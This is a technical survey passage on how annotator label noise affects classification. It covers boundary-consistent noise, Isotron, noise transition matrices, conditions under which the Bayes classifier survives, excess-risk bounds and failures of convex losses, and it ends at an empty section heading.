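Class-symmetric noise and boundary-consistent noise protect different things, and neither protects the scale, meaning the probabilities themselves.

| Noise | One-half boundary | Order | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-symmetric, flip rate below one half | kept | may change | lost |
| Boundary-consistent, flip rates differ by class | may move | kept | lost |
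| Both class-symmetric and boundary-consistent | kept | kept | lost |

The previous section's annotators, who miss 30% of pneumonia cases and raise no false alarms, belong in the second row. They turn every η into 0.7η, which keeps the cases in the same order.

An example that Menon and colleagues trace to Du and Cai shows how completely the scale can disappear, even in the third row. Let z be an input's signed distance from a flat boundary. In one world, the true label is 1 whenever z is positive and 0 whenever it is negative, and annotators flip labels at the rate 1/(1 + e^|z|). This rate approaches one half at the boundary and is about 12% at a distance of 2. The noisy posterior is then

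η̃ = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

which is the curve that logistic regression, a standard statistical model, assumes for the true probabilities. In a second world, that curve is the clean posterior and every label is correct. At z = 2, η̃ is 0.88 in both worlds, although η is 1 in the first and 0.88 in the second. Someone who knew that the true labels were certain could deduce the flip rate at every distance.

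### What a correct order is good for

If the scores put the X-rays in the correct order and the hospital's radiologists have time for 50 urgent readings, they can read the 50 X-rays with the highest scores. If they want to read every X-ray with at least a 10% chance of pneumonia, they need further data to recalibrate the scores, because the order alone does not determine where to stop.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is a common measure of ranking quality. The curve plots the share of true 1s a model classifies correctly against the share of true 0s it misclassifies, as its threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen true 1 scores higher than a randomly chosen true 0, counting ties as half. Any score that ranks inputs in the order of η has the highest possible AUC. Since boundary-consistent noise preserves this order, a model with the highest possible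 AUC on the recorded labels also has the highest possible AUC on the true ones.

Models trained on finite data fall short of the best AUC. If the flip rates sum to at most 2r at every input, with r below one half, Menon and colleagues prove that

true shortfall ≤ [π̃(1 − π̃) / (π(1 − π))] × [1 / (1 − 2r)] × noisy shortfall,

where π is the share of true 1s and π̃ the share of recorded 1s. The factor 1/(1 − 2r) appears because noise of this kind can shrink the gap between two posteriors to no less than 1 − 2r times its original size. With π = 0.1, π̃ = 0.2 and r = 0.3, the two factors multiply to about 4.4, so a model within 0.01 of the best noisy AUC is within 0.044 of the best true AUC.

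The 2018 paper illustrates this with 16 equally common inputs whose clean posteriors η are 1/16, 2/16 and so on up to 1. The flip rate is 0.49 for the input with η = 1/2, and all other inputs share a lower constant rate between 0.1 and 0.4. Both the excess risk and the AUC shortfall tend to zero as the number of noisy examples grows, but more slowly when the constant rate is higher.

### The Isotron algorithm

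To exploit a surviving order, an algorithm needs a way to fit scores without knowing how the noise has distorted the scale. This is possible in the single-index model, where the clean posterior depends on the input only through a weighted sum of its features:

η(x) = u(w · x).

Here w contains one weight for each feature, and w · x is the weighted sum of the features. The curve u is unknown, but it never falls and its steepness is limited. Logistic regression is the special case in which u(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

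If the noise is boundary-consistent and the score s(x) is the same weighted sum, the noisy posterior has the same form:

η̃(x) = ũ(w · x), where ũ(z) = (1 − g1(z)) u(z) + g0(z)(1 − u(z)).

The weights stay the same, and because the noise preserves the order, ũ never falls. Only the shape of the curve changes. For example, if annotators miss 20% of true 1s and mislabel 10% of true 0s, ũ cannot go below 0.1 or above 0.8. Ordinary logistic regression assumes a curve that runs from 0 to 1, so it fits the wrong shape.

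Isotron, which Kalai and Sastry introduced in 2009, learns the weights and the curve together:

1. Set all weights to zero and choose a simple starting curve.
2. For each training example, subtract the predicted probability from the recorded label. Multiply the difference by the example's features, average the results over all examples, and add this average to the weights.
3. Sort the examples by their new weighted sums and find the never-falling curve with the smallest squared distance from the recorded labels.
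4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new weights and curve.

A simple algorithm solves step 3 by averaging neighbouring values that are out of order. If the recorded labels, sorted by weighted sum, are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, it replaces the second and third with their average, which gives fitted values of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. With more examples, it keeps merging neighbouring groups until no value is lower than the one before it.

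Menon and colleagues prove that a variant with a limit on the curve's steepness approaches the best possible true AUC as the amount of noisy data grows, provided the flip rates change gradually with the weighted sum. If the noise is also class-symmetric, the classifier that predicts class 1 wherever the fitted curve is above one half approaches the Bayes classifier. The algorithm does not need to be given u or the flip rates. But the guarantee requires the flip rates to be functions of the same weighted sum as the clean posterior, so it does not apply when the errors depend on image quality that is unrelated to the diagnosis.

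### Isotron on simulated and handwritten data

Menon and colleagues (2016) first tested Isotron on simulated points in two dimensions. The true class depended on whether z, the sum of the two coordinates, was positive, and the flip rate was 1/(1 + e^|z|), as in the first of the two worlds above. After training on 5,000 noisy examples, Isotron classified 99.46% of 5,000 new points correctly.

They then used images of handwritten digits from the standard USPS and MNIST collections, classifying 0 against 9 in USPS and 6 against 7 in MNIST. They removed images close to the boundary so that a linear model could separate the digits perfectly, then flipped training labels more often for the remaining images closest to it. They compared against ridge regression, a linear model fitted by least squares with a penalty on large weights. The table shows average accuracy on correctly labelled test images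 over 25 rounds of flipping.

| Digits | Labels flipped | Ridge regression | Isotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS, 0 or 9 | 11.8% | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| USPS, 0 or 9 | 26.6% | 89.9% | 92.4% |
| USPS, 0 or 9 | 37.7% | 74.1% | 78.6% |
| USPS, 0 or 9 | 43.8% | 61.9% | 64.7% |
| MNIST, 6 or 7 | 16.0% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| MNIST, 6 or 7 | 30.0% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| MNIST, 6 or 7 | 39.5% | 82.6% | 87.7% |
| MNIST, 6 or 7 | 44.6% | 68.7% | 80.9% |

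Isotron has no advantage when there are few label errors, and does slightly worse on USPS at 11.8% noise. On MNIST, its lead grows with the noise, reaching 12 percentage points. On USPS at the highest noise level, it leads by about 3 points, which is less than the 4-point standard error of its own average.

The 2018 paper repeats the exercise with a different noise formula, which caps the flip rate at a chosen maximum, and adds logistic regression.

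| Highest flip rate | USPS: ridge | USPS: logistic | USPS: Isotron | MNIST: ridge | MNIST: logistic | MNIST: Isotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.3 | 92.3% | 87.6% | 97.3% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| 0.4 | 82.4% | 79.6% | 89.2% | 96.8% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 70.1% | 72.4% | 93.9% | 93.6% | 99.3% |

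Because the researchers generated the noise themselves, these results show that Isotron can cope with boundary-consistent noise, but not that real annotators produce it. To test whether they do, Menon and colleagues ran Isotron on 12 benchmark datasets with their original labels. It was the most accurate of the three methods on nine of them, in one case by 11 points, and they conclude that the noise model describes real labelling to some extent. This evidence is weak because Isotron can adapt the shape of its curve, which may help even when every label is correct, and because several of its leads are within the margin of error.

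### When errors help

Where errors fall can matter more than how many there are. Mazumdar and colleagues study normally distributed data in which a flat boundary cuts off a rare class. Their method averages all inputs with the rarer recorded label, then orients the boundary using the direction from the centre of the data to this average.

If the rare class makes up 1% of inputs, its true members lie on average about 2.7 standard deviations from the centre in the right direction. With a constant flip rate of 10%, about 92% of the recorded rare labels are false. Because these come from all over the common class, the average of the inputs labelled rare moves to within 0.2 standard deviations of the centre, where chance variation easily hides its direction. But if errors concentrate near the boundary, the falsely labelled inputs lie in roughly the same direction as the rare class, so they also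 help to estimate the boundary's orientation. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that their method then needs as many examples as it would with perfect labels, up to logarithmic factors. This holds even if the flip rate reaches one half at the boundary, as long as it keeps falling with distance.

Noisy labels can be better than true ones for learning the Bayes classifier's decision. Suppose annotators label 1,000 indistinguishable X-rays with η = 0.6, seeing only the image and always recording the likelier diagnosis. They record pneumonia every time and are wrong 400 times. But each of their labels matches the Bayes classifier's decision, whereas 40% of the true labels do not.

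Cannings and colleagues prove that a milder tendency of this kind speeds up learning. They assume that, near the boundary, ρ0(x) = g(η(x)) and ρ1(x) = g(1 − η(x)) for some smooth function g. The chance of mistaking a benign tumour for a malignant one then depends on how malignant it looks, and the chance of the opposite mistake depends in the same way on how benign it looks. The two flip rates are equal at η = 1/2, and close to that point

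η̃ − 1/2 ≈ m (η − 1/2), where m = 1 − 2g(1/2) + g′(1/2)

and g′(1/2) is the slope of g at one half. If this slope is greater than 2g(1/2), then m is greater than one. The noise pushes the posterior away from one half, and recorded labels agree with the Bayes classifier more often than true labels do.

Their result concerns the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote among the k training examples most similar to the new input. With n examples and d features, where d is at least 5, its excess risk under suitable conditions is approximately

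B1/(k m²) + B2 (k/n)^(4/d),

where B1 and B2 are constants that do not depend on the noise. The first term comes from chance variation in the vote, and the second from consulting neighbours that differ from the new input. A larger m makes the votes more decisive, so fewer neighbours are enough, and those neighbours can be closer. With k adjusted accordingly, both terms change by the factor m^(−8/(d + 4)).

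The table applies this to five features and g(1/2 + t) = 0.1(1 + ht), so the flip rate at the boundary is always 10%. The last column is the excess risk with noisy labels divided by the excess risk with perfect labels.

| h | Noisy posterior at η = 0.6 | m | Ratio of excess risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 1.37 |
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.8 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.9 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
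| 3 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.92 |

In simulations with two kinds of data, the measured ratios were close to these predictions, especially for the last three rows. Support vector machines, another common type of classifier, behaved similarly.

Class-symmetric noise can never help in this way, because its multiplier 1 − 2f is at most one. Noise that satisfies the second boundary-consistency condition can't either, because m exceeds one only if false alarms become more common as η rises past one half, and the condition requires them to stay level or fall. Since m is positive, the order near the boundary still survives, so the three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. However, the scores are now too far from one half. With h = 3, a model that fits the recorded labels gives a score of 0.61 where the true probability is 0.6, and with annotators who always choose the likelier diagnosis it gives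 a score of 1.

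## Does the most likely class survive when there are more than two classes?

The results so far apply to two classes, where a wrong label can only be the other class. With more classes, it also matters which wrong class annotators choose. With 10 classes, the most likely class can stay the same even when almost 90% of labels are wrong, if annotators spread their errors evenly over the wrong classes. If they favour one wrong class, far fewer errors can change the most likely class.

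### The transition matrix

With K classes, the clean posterior η(x) is a list of K probabilities, one for each true class, and the noisy posterior η̃(x) is the corresponding list for the recorded label. The noise transition matrix T(x) links the two. Its entry in row i and column j, Tij(x), is the probability that annotators record class j when the true class of input x is i. Each row sums to one, and the diagonal entry Tii(x) is the probability of a correct label, so the flip rate of class i is 1 − Tii(x).

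A recorded label j can come from any true class, so its probability is a sum over all of them:

η̃j(x) = η1(x) T1j(x) + η2(x) T2j(x) + … + ηK(x) TKj(x).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 blurred photographs that no model could tell apart, 400 show cats, 350 show dogs and 250 show rabbits. Annotators label a fifth of the cats as dogs and make no other mistakes.

| True class | Recorded as cat | Recorded as dog | Recorded as rabbit |
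|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rabbit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The photographs are labeled as 320 cats, 430 dogs and 250 rabbits. Only 8% of these labels are wrong, but they change the clean posterior of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) to a noisy posterior of (0.32, 0.43, 0.25). The Bayes classifier predicts "cat" and is wrong on 60% of these photographs, while a model that fits the noisy labels perfectly predicts "dog" and is wrong on 65%.

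### Why one half is no longer the limit

With two classes, the most likely class stays the same if both classes have the same flip rate and it is below one half. With three classes, this is not enough. Suppose 1,000 photographs show 400 cats, 350 dogs and 250 rabbits, and annotators record 30% of cats as dogs, 30% of dogs as rabbits and 30% of rabbits as cats. Every class has a flip rate of 0.3, but the photographs receive 355 cat labels, 365 dog labels and 280 rabbit labels, so the most common class changes from cat to dog.

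With more than two classes, the most likely class can survive even when more than half the labels are wrong. Suppose there are ten classes and annotators mislabel 80% of a set of clear cat photographs, choosing each of the nine wrong classes equally often. Each wrong class then gets about 9% of the labels and "cat" gets 20%, so "cat" is still the most common label.

### If the true label is certain

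Zhu and colleagues call a problem immune to label noise if the clean and noisy posteriors have the same most likely class (or classes, if several tie) at every input. They prove two theorems about when this happens.

One theorem covers data in which the input determines the true label. Such a problem is immune to label noise if and only if each row of the transition matrix has its unique maximum on the diagonal at every input. This means that for each true class, annotators must record the correct label more often than any single wrong one.

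The proof is short. If the true class is certainly i, then ηi = 1 and the other probabilities are zero, so the noisy posterior is simply row i of the matrix. Its largest entry is in position i exactly when the diagonal entry is the largest in the row. (At any one input, only the row of its true class matters. The theorem asks for every row because any class might be the true one.)

*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) had already shown that a dominant diagonal is sufficient for certain constant-sum losses when the best classifier has zero risk. Zhu and colleagues add that it is also necessary.

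"Dominant diagonal" can mean different things. In linear algebra, it usually means that each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the others in its row, which here requires every class's flip rate to be below one half. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) assumes that annotators record a class more often when it is true than when any other class is true, which compares entries within a column of T instead of a row. With two classes, this assumption requires only that the flip rates sum to less than one, which does not guarantee that the most likely class stays the same.

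### If the true label may be uncertain

The other theorem assumes nothing about the clean posterior. The top class then survives for every possible clean posterior exactly when the matrix has this form at each input:

- annotators record the correct class with probability 1 − f(x), whatever the true class is;
- they record each wrong class with probability f(x)/(K − 1);
- f(x) is below (K − 1)/K.

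The flip rate may vary between inputs, but at each input it must be the same for all true classes, and the errors must be spread evenly across the other classes. With two classes, this is class-symmetric noise with a flip rate below one half.

To see why such noise is harmless, substitute these probabilities into the linking equation:

η̃k = (1 − f) ηk + [f/(K − 1)] (1 − ηk) = [1 − Kf/(K − 1)] ηk + f/(K − 1).

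The noise multiplies every class probability by the same factor and then adds the same constant. The factor is positive when f is below (K − 1)/K, so the most likely class stays the most likely. Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, point out that the other classes at an input also keep their order.

The converse is more surprising. Zhu and colleagues prove it by considering a few special clean posteriors:

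1. If all K classes are equally likely, they must remain equally likely after the noise. Every column of the matrix must therefore have the same sum. The whole matrix sums to K, so each column sums to one.
2. If class k is impossible and the others are equally likely, the noisy probability of class j is (1 − Tkj)/(K − 1). The other K − 1 classes must stay tied, so Tkj must be the same for every wrong class j. Errors on class k are therefore evenly spread.
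3. Write ek for the common value of the wrong entries in row k. Column j sums to one only if K ej equals e1 + … + eK. This holds for every j, so all the ek are equal and every class has the same flip rate.
4. If one class is certain, its diagonal entry must exceed the wrong entries in its row. This requires 1 − (K − 1)e > e, so e is below 1/K and the flip rate is below (K − 1)/K.

Exact ties are rare in practice, but label noise can reverse a near-tie. Suppose 1,000 photographs show 380 cats, 400 dogs and 220 rabbits, and annotators record a fifth of the rabbits as cats. The labels then show 424 cats, 400 dogs and 176 rabbits. The most common class changes from dog to cat, even though the annotators labelled every cat and dog correctly. This cannot happen with two classes, because there is no third class to be mislabelled as one of them.

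### How ambiguous an input must be

Uneven label errors can change the most likely class at some inputs, but not at all of them. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) show that when the true label is uncertain, the most likely class can change even if the noise matrix has a dominant diagonal. They expect this to happen mostly at ambiguous inputs.

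A simple bound shows how ambiguous. Let a be the most likely true class, and let m be the gap between the diagonal entry in its row and the largest wrong entry. In the worst case, annotators always record the other true classes as one rival class b. The lead of a over b in the noisy posterior is therefore at least

m ηa − (1 − ηa),

which is positive when ηa is above 1/(1 + m). For the annotators who record a fifth of cats as dogs, m is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the threshold is 0.625. If at least 63% of the photographs show cats, "cat" remains the top class however the annotators label the dogs and rabbits.

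### The (K − 1)/K limit in simulations

The limit of (K − 1)/K is the error rate of random guessing. An annotator who picks one of ten classes at random is wrong 90% of the time, and the labels carry no information about the true class. If errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes, the correct class is the most common label at any error rate below the limit, for an input whose true class is certain. With 1,000 classes, the limit is 99.9%.

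Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing a growing share of training labels with randomly chosen wrong ones and training as if the labels were correct. They used logistic regression on two overlapping groups of simulated points, a small neural network on the ten MNIST digits, and a linear model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The linear model used image features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test data, averaged over five runs for the points and the digits.

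| Wrong training labels | Points, 2 classes | MNIST, 10 classes | CIFAR-10, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| 40% | 89.2% | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 65.1% | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| 60% | 11.7% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| 80% | 8.3% | 91.3% | 95.5% |
| 85% | 8.5% | 84.9% | 76.9% |
| 90% | 8.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% |
| 95% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

(For the simulated points, two of the five runs have identical results at every noise level, so the averages may really rest on four.)

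Accuracy collapses at around 50% noise with two classes and between 85% and 90% noise with ten. It starts to fall a little earlier because the training data are finite. With ten classes and 85% noise, the correct class gets 15% of the labels and each wrong class gets 9.4%, but chance variation can hide this difference. Beyond 90% noise, the correct class is the least common label, so a model that fits the labels well predicts a wrong class.

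Even below the limit, the class probabilities remain unknown. For example, suppose a noisy posterior is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the errors are evenly spread. If every label is correct, the clean posterior is the same, but if the flip rate is 0.4, the highest possible here, the clean posterior is (0.75, 0.25, 0). Olmin and Lindsten prove that the noisy posterior is not calibrated for the true labels. When they trained a network on two-class data, flipping 20% of the labels reduced its accuracy only from 99.2% to 98.4% but made its predictions clearly less confident.

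### Confusions between similar classes

Real labelling errors are rarely spread evenly across the wrong classes. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* attributes errors in crowdsourced image labelling mainly to confusion between similar classes. Someone who mislabels a cat is more likely to write "dog" than "truck".

Suppose the true label is certain and annotators mislabel a fraction f of a class's examples, spreading the errors evenly over s wrong classes. The correct class gets a share 1 − f of the labels and each of those wrong classes gets f/s, so the correct class is the most common label only if f is below s/(s + 1). If all errors go to one similar class, the limit is 50%, however many classes there are.

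Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) tested these limits in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise* by flipping CIFAR-10 labels to the s classes that looked most similar. The table shows the results for CleanLab, which removes likely labelling errors before training.

| Similar classes receiving errors | Limit | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
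| 1 | 50% | 88.4% | 83.4% | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 67% | 88.9% | 86.3% | 73.1% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 83% | 88.9% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 50.7% |

In each row, accuracy falls most steeply near the predicted limit. Having more classes did not help much. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the accuracy of another method, MixUp, fell from 50.7% at 40% noise to 18.6% at 60% when all errors went to one class.

Oyen and colleagues apply the same limits, as an approximation, to inputs with uncertain labels, where the limits can be far too high. The three-way confusion of cats, dogs and rabbits changed the top class at a flip rate of 30%. The most damaging error at any input is to record the top class as the runner-up, because this lowers the top class's share of labels and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. If the clean posterior is 0.40 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.25 for rabbit, the top class changes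 once annotators record more than 6.25% of cats as dogs. With evenly spread errors, the top class would stay the same at any flip rate below 67%.

If annotators confuse two classes at the same rate in both directions, and that rate is below one half, the two classes keep their order, but a third class can overtake the larger one. Suppose 500 photographs show cats, 50 show dogs and 450 show rabbits, and annotators mislabel a fifth of the cats as dogs and a fifth of the dogs as cats. They record 410 cats, 140 dogs and 450 rabbits, so rabbits become the most common class. Merging cats and dogs into one class removes these errors and gives the correct total of 550. But someone who knows only that the two error rates are equal and below one half can conclude only that there are between 410 and 550 cats, which could be more or fewer than the 450 rabbits.

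For most real datasets, whether the most likely class survives label noise depends on clear inputs rather than on evenly spread errors. If nearly every photograph has an obvious true class, annotators can confuse similar classes fairly often without changing the most likely class for many photographs. This fits the high accuracy that Zhu and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 images with human labelling errors. Where the classes overlap, as with early symptoms of related diseases, much rarer confusions can change the most likely class.

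### Correcting uneven errors

Some uneven errors are easy to correct if we know their rates. Novello and Tonello (2025), in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, study annotators who wrongly record class j at a rate ej that is the same for every other true class. This might describe people who have a favourite answer when they are unsure. The noisy posterior is then

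η̃j = (1 − e1 − … − eK) ηj + ej.

If the noise rates are 0.02 for "cat", 0.02 for "dog" and 0.2 for "rabbit", the clean posterior (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) becomes (0.324, 0.286, 0.39). "Rabbit", the least likely class, now has the highest probability. Subtracting each class's rate gives (0.304, 0.266, 0.19), which restores the original order.

For more general errors, we can solve for the clean posterior if we know the transition matrix and it is invertible. In practice, even knowing the matrix exactly may not be enough. Feng and colleagues trained neural networks with a standard correction that used the exact matrix. Test accuracy rose early in training but later fell to the level of networks trained without correction, because the networks had memorised the individual noisy labels.

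## How well can the surviving boundary be learned?

With a finite dataset, a learner can only get close to the best classifier for the recorded labels, and a classifier that falls slightly short of the best on recorded labels can fall further short on true labels. Some common methods miss a surviving boundary even with unlimited data, and others would find it but take too long to run.

### From noisy errors to true errors

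Call a classifier's error rate on recorded labels, minus the lowest possible such rate, its noisy excess risk. Under class-symmetric noise, a wrong decision at input x adds |2η − 1| to the true error rate there, but only (1 − 2f)|2η − 1| to the noisy one. If no flip rate exceeds ρmax, averaging over inputs gives a bound that Menon and colleagues prove:

true excess risk ≤ noisy excess risk / (1 − 2ρmax).

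| Highest flip rate | Factor | True excess risk if the noisy one is 1% | Labels needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | at most 1.25% | 1.6 times |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | at most 2.5% | 6.25 times |
| 0.45 | 10 | at most 10% | 100 times |

The last column assumes that excess risk falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. This is the usual worst-case rate, and at this rate, offsetting a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many labels. If the flip rate is the same everywhere, the two sides of the bound are equal.

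A few very noisy inputs can make this bound useless. Suppose the flip rate is at most 0.1 for 98% of inputs and 0.499 for the other 2%. The factor is then 500, and a noisy excess risk of 1% gives a bound of 500%. Cannings and colleagues prove a sharper form that sets the worst inputs aside. For any positive κ,

true excess risk ≤ κ × (noisy excess risk) + (share of inputs where |2η − 1| > κ|2η̃ − 1|).

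With κ = 1.25, only the very noisy 2% of inputs count towards the second term, and the bound is 1.25% + 2% = 3.25%.

They also cover unequal flip rates. If the two rates sum to at most 2ρ*, and the ratio in their survival condition is at most some a* < 1, the factor is 1/[(1 − 2ρ*)(1 − a*)]. With flip rates of 0.16 and 0.14, and no η between 0.4 and 0.6, the ratio is at most 0.14 and the factor is 1.67, compared with 1.43 for equal rates of 0.15.

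### Relative signal strength

These bounds assume that the noise preserves the Bayes classifier. Zhu and colleagues drop that assumption by measuring, at each input, how much of the evidence for the right decision remains. For two classes, their relative signal strength is

M(x) = (η̃(x) − 1/2) / (η(x) − 1/2),

or zero if this is negative. Under class-symmetric noise it equals 1 − 2f. For the annotators who miss 30% of pneumonia cases and raise no false alarms, it varies with η:

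| Clean posterior η | Noisy posterior η̃ | Relative signal strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.28 | 2.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.325 |

At η = 0.6 the noise reverses the decision. At η = 0.4 it moves the posterior further towards the correct answer, so the strength is above one. At η = 0.75 the noise leaves the decision unchanged, but getting the noisy posterior two standard errors above one half takes about 1,600 labels, compared with about 12 if the labels were perfect.

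With more than two classes, the measure divides the top class's lead over each other class after the noise by its lead before the noise, and takes the smallest ratio. If the clean posterior is (0, 1, 0) and the noisy one is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the second class's lead shrinks from 1 to 0.3 over the first class and from 1 to 0.5 over the third, so the strength is 0.3.

A noisy posterior can be closer to the clean posterior than another noisy posterior is, yet have lower relative signal strength. For a clean posterior of (0.05, 0.7, 0.25), the noisy posterior (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) is closer in Kullback–Leibler divergence than (0.25, 0.7, 0.05) is, but its relative signal strength is slightly lower, at 0.67 compared with 0.69.

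### Why ignoring the noise is hard to beat

The simplest way to learn from noisy labels is to treat them as correct and choose the classifier that makes the fewest errors on them. Let ε be the share of inputs whose relative signal strength is at most κ. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected excess risk of this method is at most about

ε + (1/κ) √(V/n),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here V measures how rich the family of classifiers is, and the family must contain the best classifier for the recorded labels.

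They also prove a lower bound. For any method that uses only noisy labels, there is a problem with the same ε and κ where its expected excess risk is at least

(1 − 1/K) ε + c (1/κ) √(1/n),

where K is the number of classes and c is a constant. With two classes and ε = 4%, even unlimited noisy data leave an excess risk of at least 2 percentage points in the worst case. Ignoring the noise leaves at most 4.

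The first term arises because the correct decisions can be opposite even when the noisy labels are identical, as at the two hospitals. Any fixed answer is wrong at one hospital, while a coin toss is wrong half the time at both. If the true labels are certain, tossing a coin on the low-signal inputs therefore adds ε/2 to the error rate, while a fixed answer can add as much as ε. But a learner cannot identify the low-signal inputs from the noisy labels, so it cannot limit the coin tosses to them.

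This result concerns the worst case when nothing else is known about the noise, so correcting for noise can still help. If the hospital knows its annotators' flip rates, for example, it can shift the threshold on the noisy posterior and correct every decision that the noise reversed.

The first term also counts inputs where the decision survives with a weak signal, even though enough data would reveal the right decision for them. Zhu and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which the share of inputs with strength at most κ is at most Cκ^α + ε for every κ. In this version, ε only has to cover the inputs where the clean and noisy decisions differ. The remaining error shrinks like n^(−α/(2 + 2α)). When α = 1, this rate is n^(−1/4), so halving the remaining error takes 16 times as many labels instead of 4 times as many.

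Im and Grigas had reached a similar conclusion with a cruder bound. Mislabelling a share r of the data changes any classifier's measured error rate by at most r, so noise can only swap the ranking of classifiers whose error rates are fairly close. They show that if the two flip rates never sum to more than ρ, ignoring the noise gives an error rate within 3ρ of the best in the family, plus a term that vanishes with more data. They also show that no method can guarantee a gap smaller than ρ/16. Both bounds are proportional to ρ, so ignoring the noise is optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor is large. For ρ = 0.2, the bounds are 60 and 1.25 percentage points.

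Their upper bound also does not shrink when the two flip rates are equal. If both rates are 0.1 everywhere, the bound is still 60 points, while Zhu and colleagues' first term is zero. However, their bound does not require the family to contain the best classifier for the recorded labels, and it applies to losses other than the 0-1 loss.

### Nearest neighbours and discriminant analysis

Combining several labels for each prediction can reduce the errors caused by label noise. Suppose the input determines the true label, and 30% of recorded labels are wrong. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example is wrong about 30% of the time, even with unlimited data. A majority vote among the 11 most similar examples is wrong about 8% of the time if they all have the same true label as the new input. Under the same condition, a vote among 101 is wrong less than 0.01% of the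 time.

Cannings and colleagues prove that the k-nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the Bayes classifier under any label noise that preserves the Bayes classifier and creates no new ties, provided k grows with the dataset but becomes an ever smaller share of it. For five features and a constant flip rate of 0.3, their formula gives a best k about 2.8 times as large as with perfect labels, and an excess risk about 2.3 times as large.

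If the inputs lie in a bounded region, a similar result holds for support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, which can fit curved boundaries. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the guaranteed rate at which they improve with more data is the same as with perfect labels. This is compatible with the earlier finding that minimising the hinge loss can fail, because that finding concerned flat boundaries.

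Linear discriminant analysis is less robust. It estimates each class's share of the data, its centre, and a spread common to both classes, then places a flat boundary as if each class were normally distributed. Cannings and colleagues give an example in which the true classes fit this assumption exactly. Class 0 makes up 90% of the data and is centred at −1 on the first coordinate, while class 1 makes up 10% and is centred at 1. Both have a standard deviation of 1. They then flip 30% of the labels at random.

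The Bayes classifier survives this noise, but discriminant analysis does not find it. The table shows what their formula gives for unlimited noisy data.

| Classifier | Predicts class 1 above | Class 1 cases missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 1.1 | 54% | 7.0% |
| Discriminant analysis on noisy labels | 2.0 | 84% | 8.6% |
| Always class 0 | never | 100% | 10.0% |

After the flips, 79% of the recorded 1s are really 0s, and the centres of the two recorded classes are only 0.3 apart instead of 2. Each recorded class is now a mixture of two normal distributions, but the method treats it as a single normal distribution. The resulting boundary here is parallel to the correct one but in the wrong place. If the classes are equally common, symmetry keeps the boundary in the right place. If one class is more common, then for a given flip rate the boundary is right only when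 the classes are one particular distance apart.

### Convex losses with simple models

Most training methods minimise a convex loss, such as the log loss or the hinge loss, because its minimum is easy to find for a linear model. Long and Servedio proved in 2008 that this approach can fail even when every label has the same chance of being flipped. According to Menon and colleagues' summary of the result, many convex losses can then produce linear classifiers that do little better than random guessing.

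A small example shows how this can happen. The table lists the inputs of class 1, each with two features. The inputs of class 0 are the same but with both signs reversed. A linear rule that checks whether the first feature is positive classifies every input correctly. If 30% of the labels are flipped, logistic regression with unlimited data gives the first feature a weight of 0.97 and the second a weight of 1.70.

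| Class 1 input | Share of class 1 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 25% | 0.97 | right |
| (0.05, 0.25) | 25% | 0.47 | right |
| (0.05, −0.05) | 50% | −0.04 | wrong |

The classifier is wrong on half the data. With 30% noise, the log loss for each class 1 input is lowest at a score of about 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7. The input (1, 0) keeps the first weight near 0.85, so the other inputs' scores are too low. Raising the second weight brings the score of (0.05, 0.25) closer to 0.85 but pushes the score of (0.05, −0.05) below zero. With perfect labels, raising the score of a class 1 input would always lower its log loss, so the weights would grow until every input was on the correct side.

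One convex loss, the unhinged loss, avoids the problem. Its penalties, 1 − v and 1 + v, sum to a constant. If the size of the weights is limited, minimising this loss makes them proportional to the average input, computed after reversing the signs of inputs labelled 0. A constant flip rate of 0.3 multiplies this average by 0.4 without changing its direction, and every decision in the example is right. But Menon and colleagues note that if the flip rate f varies between inputs, each input counts in proportion to 1 − 2f, so a linear model's boundary can still move.

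### When finding the boundary takes too long

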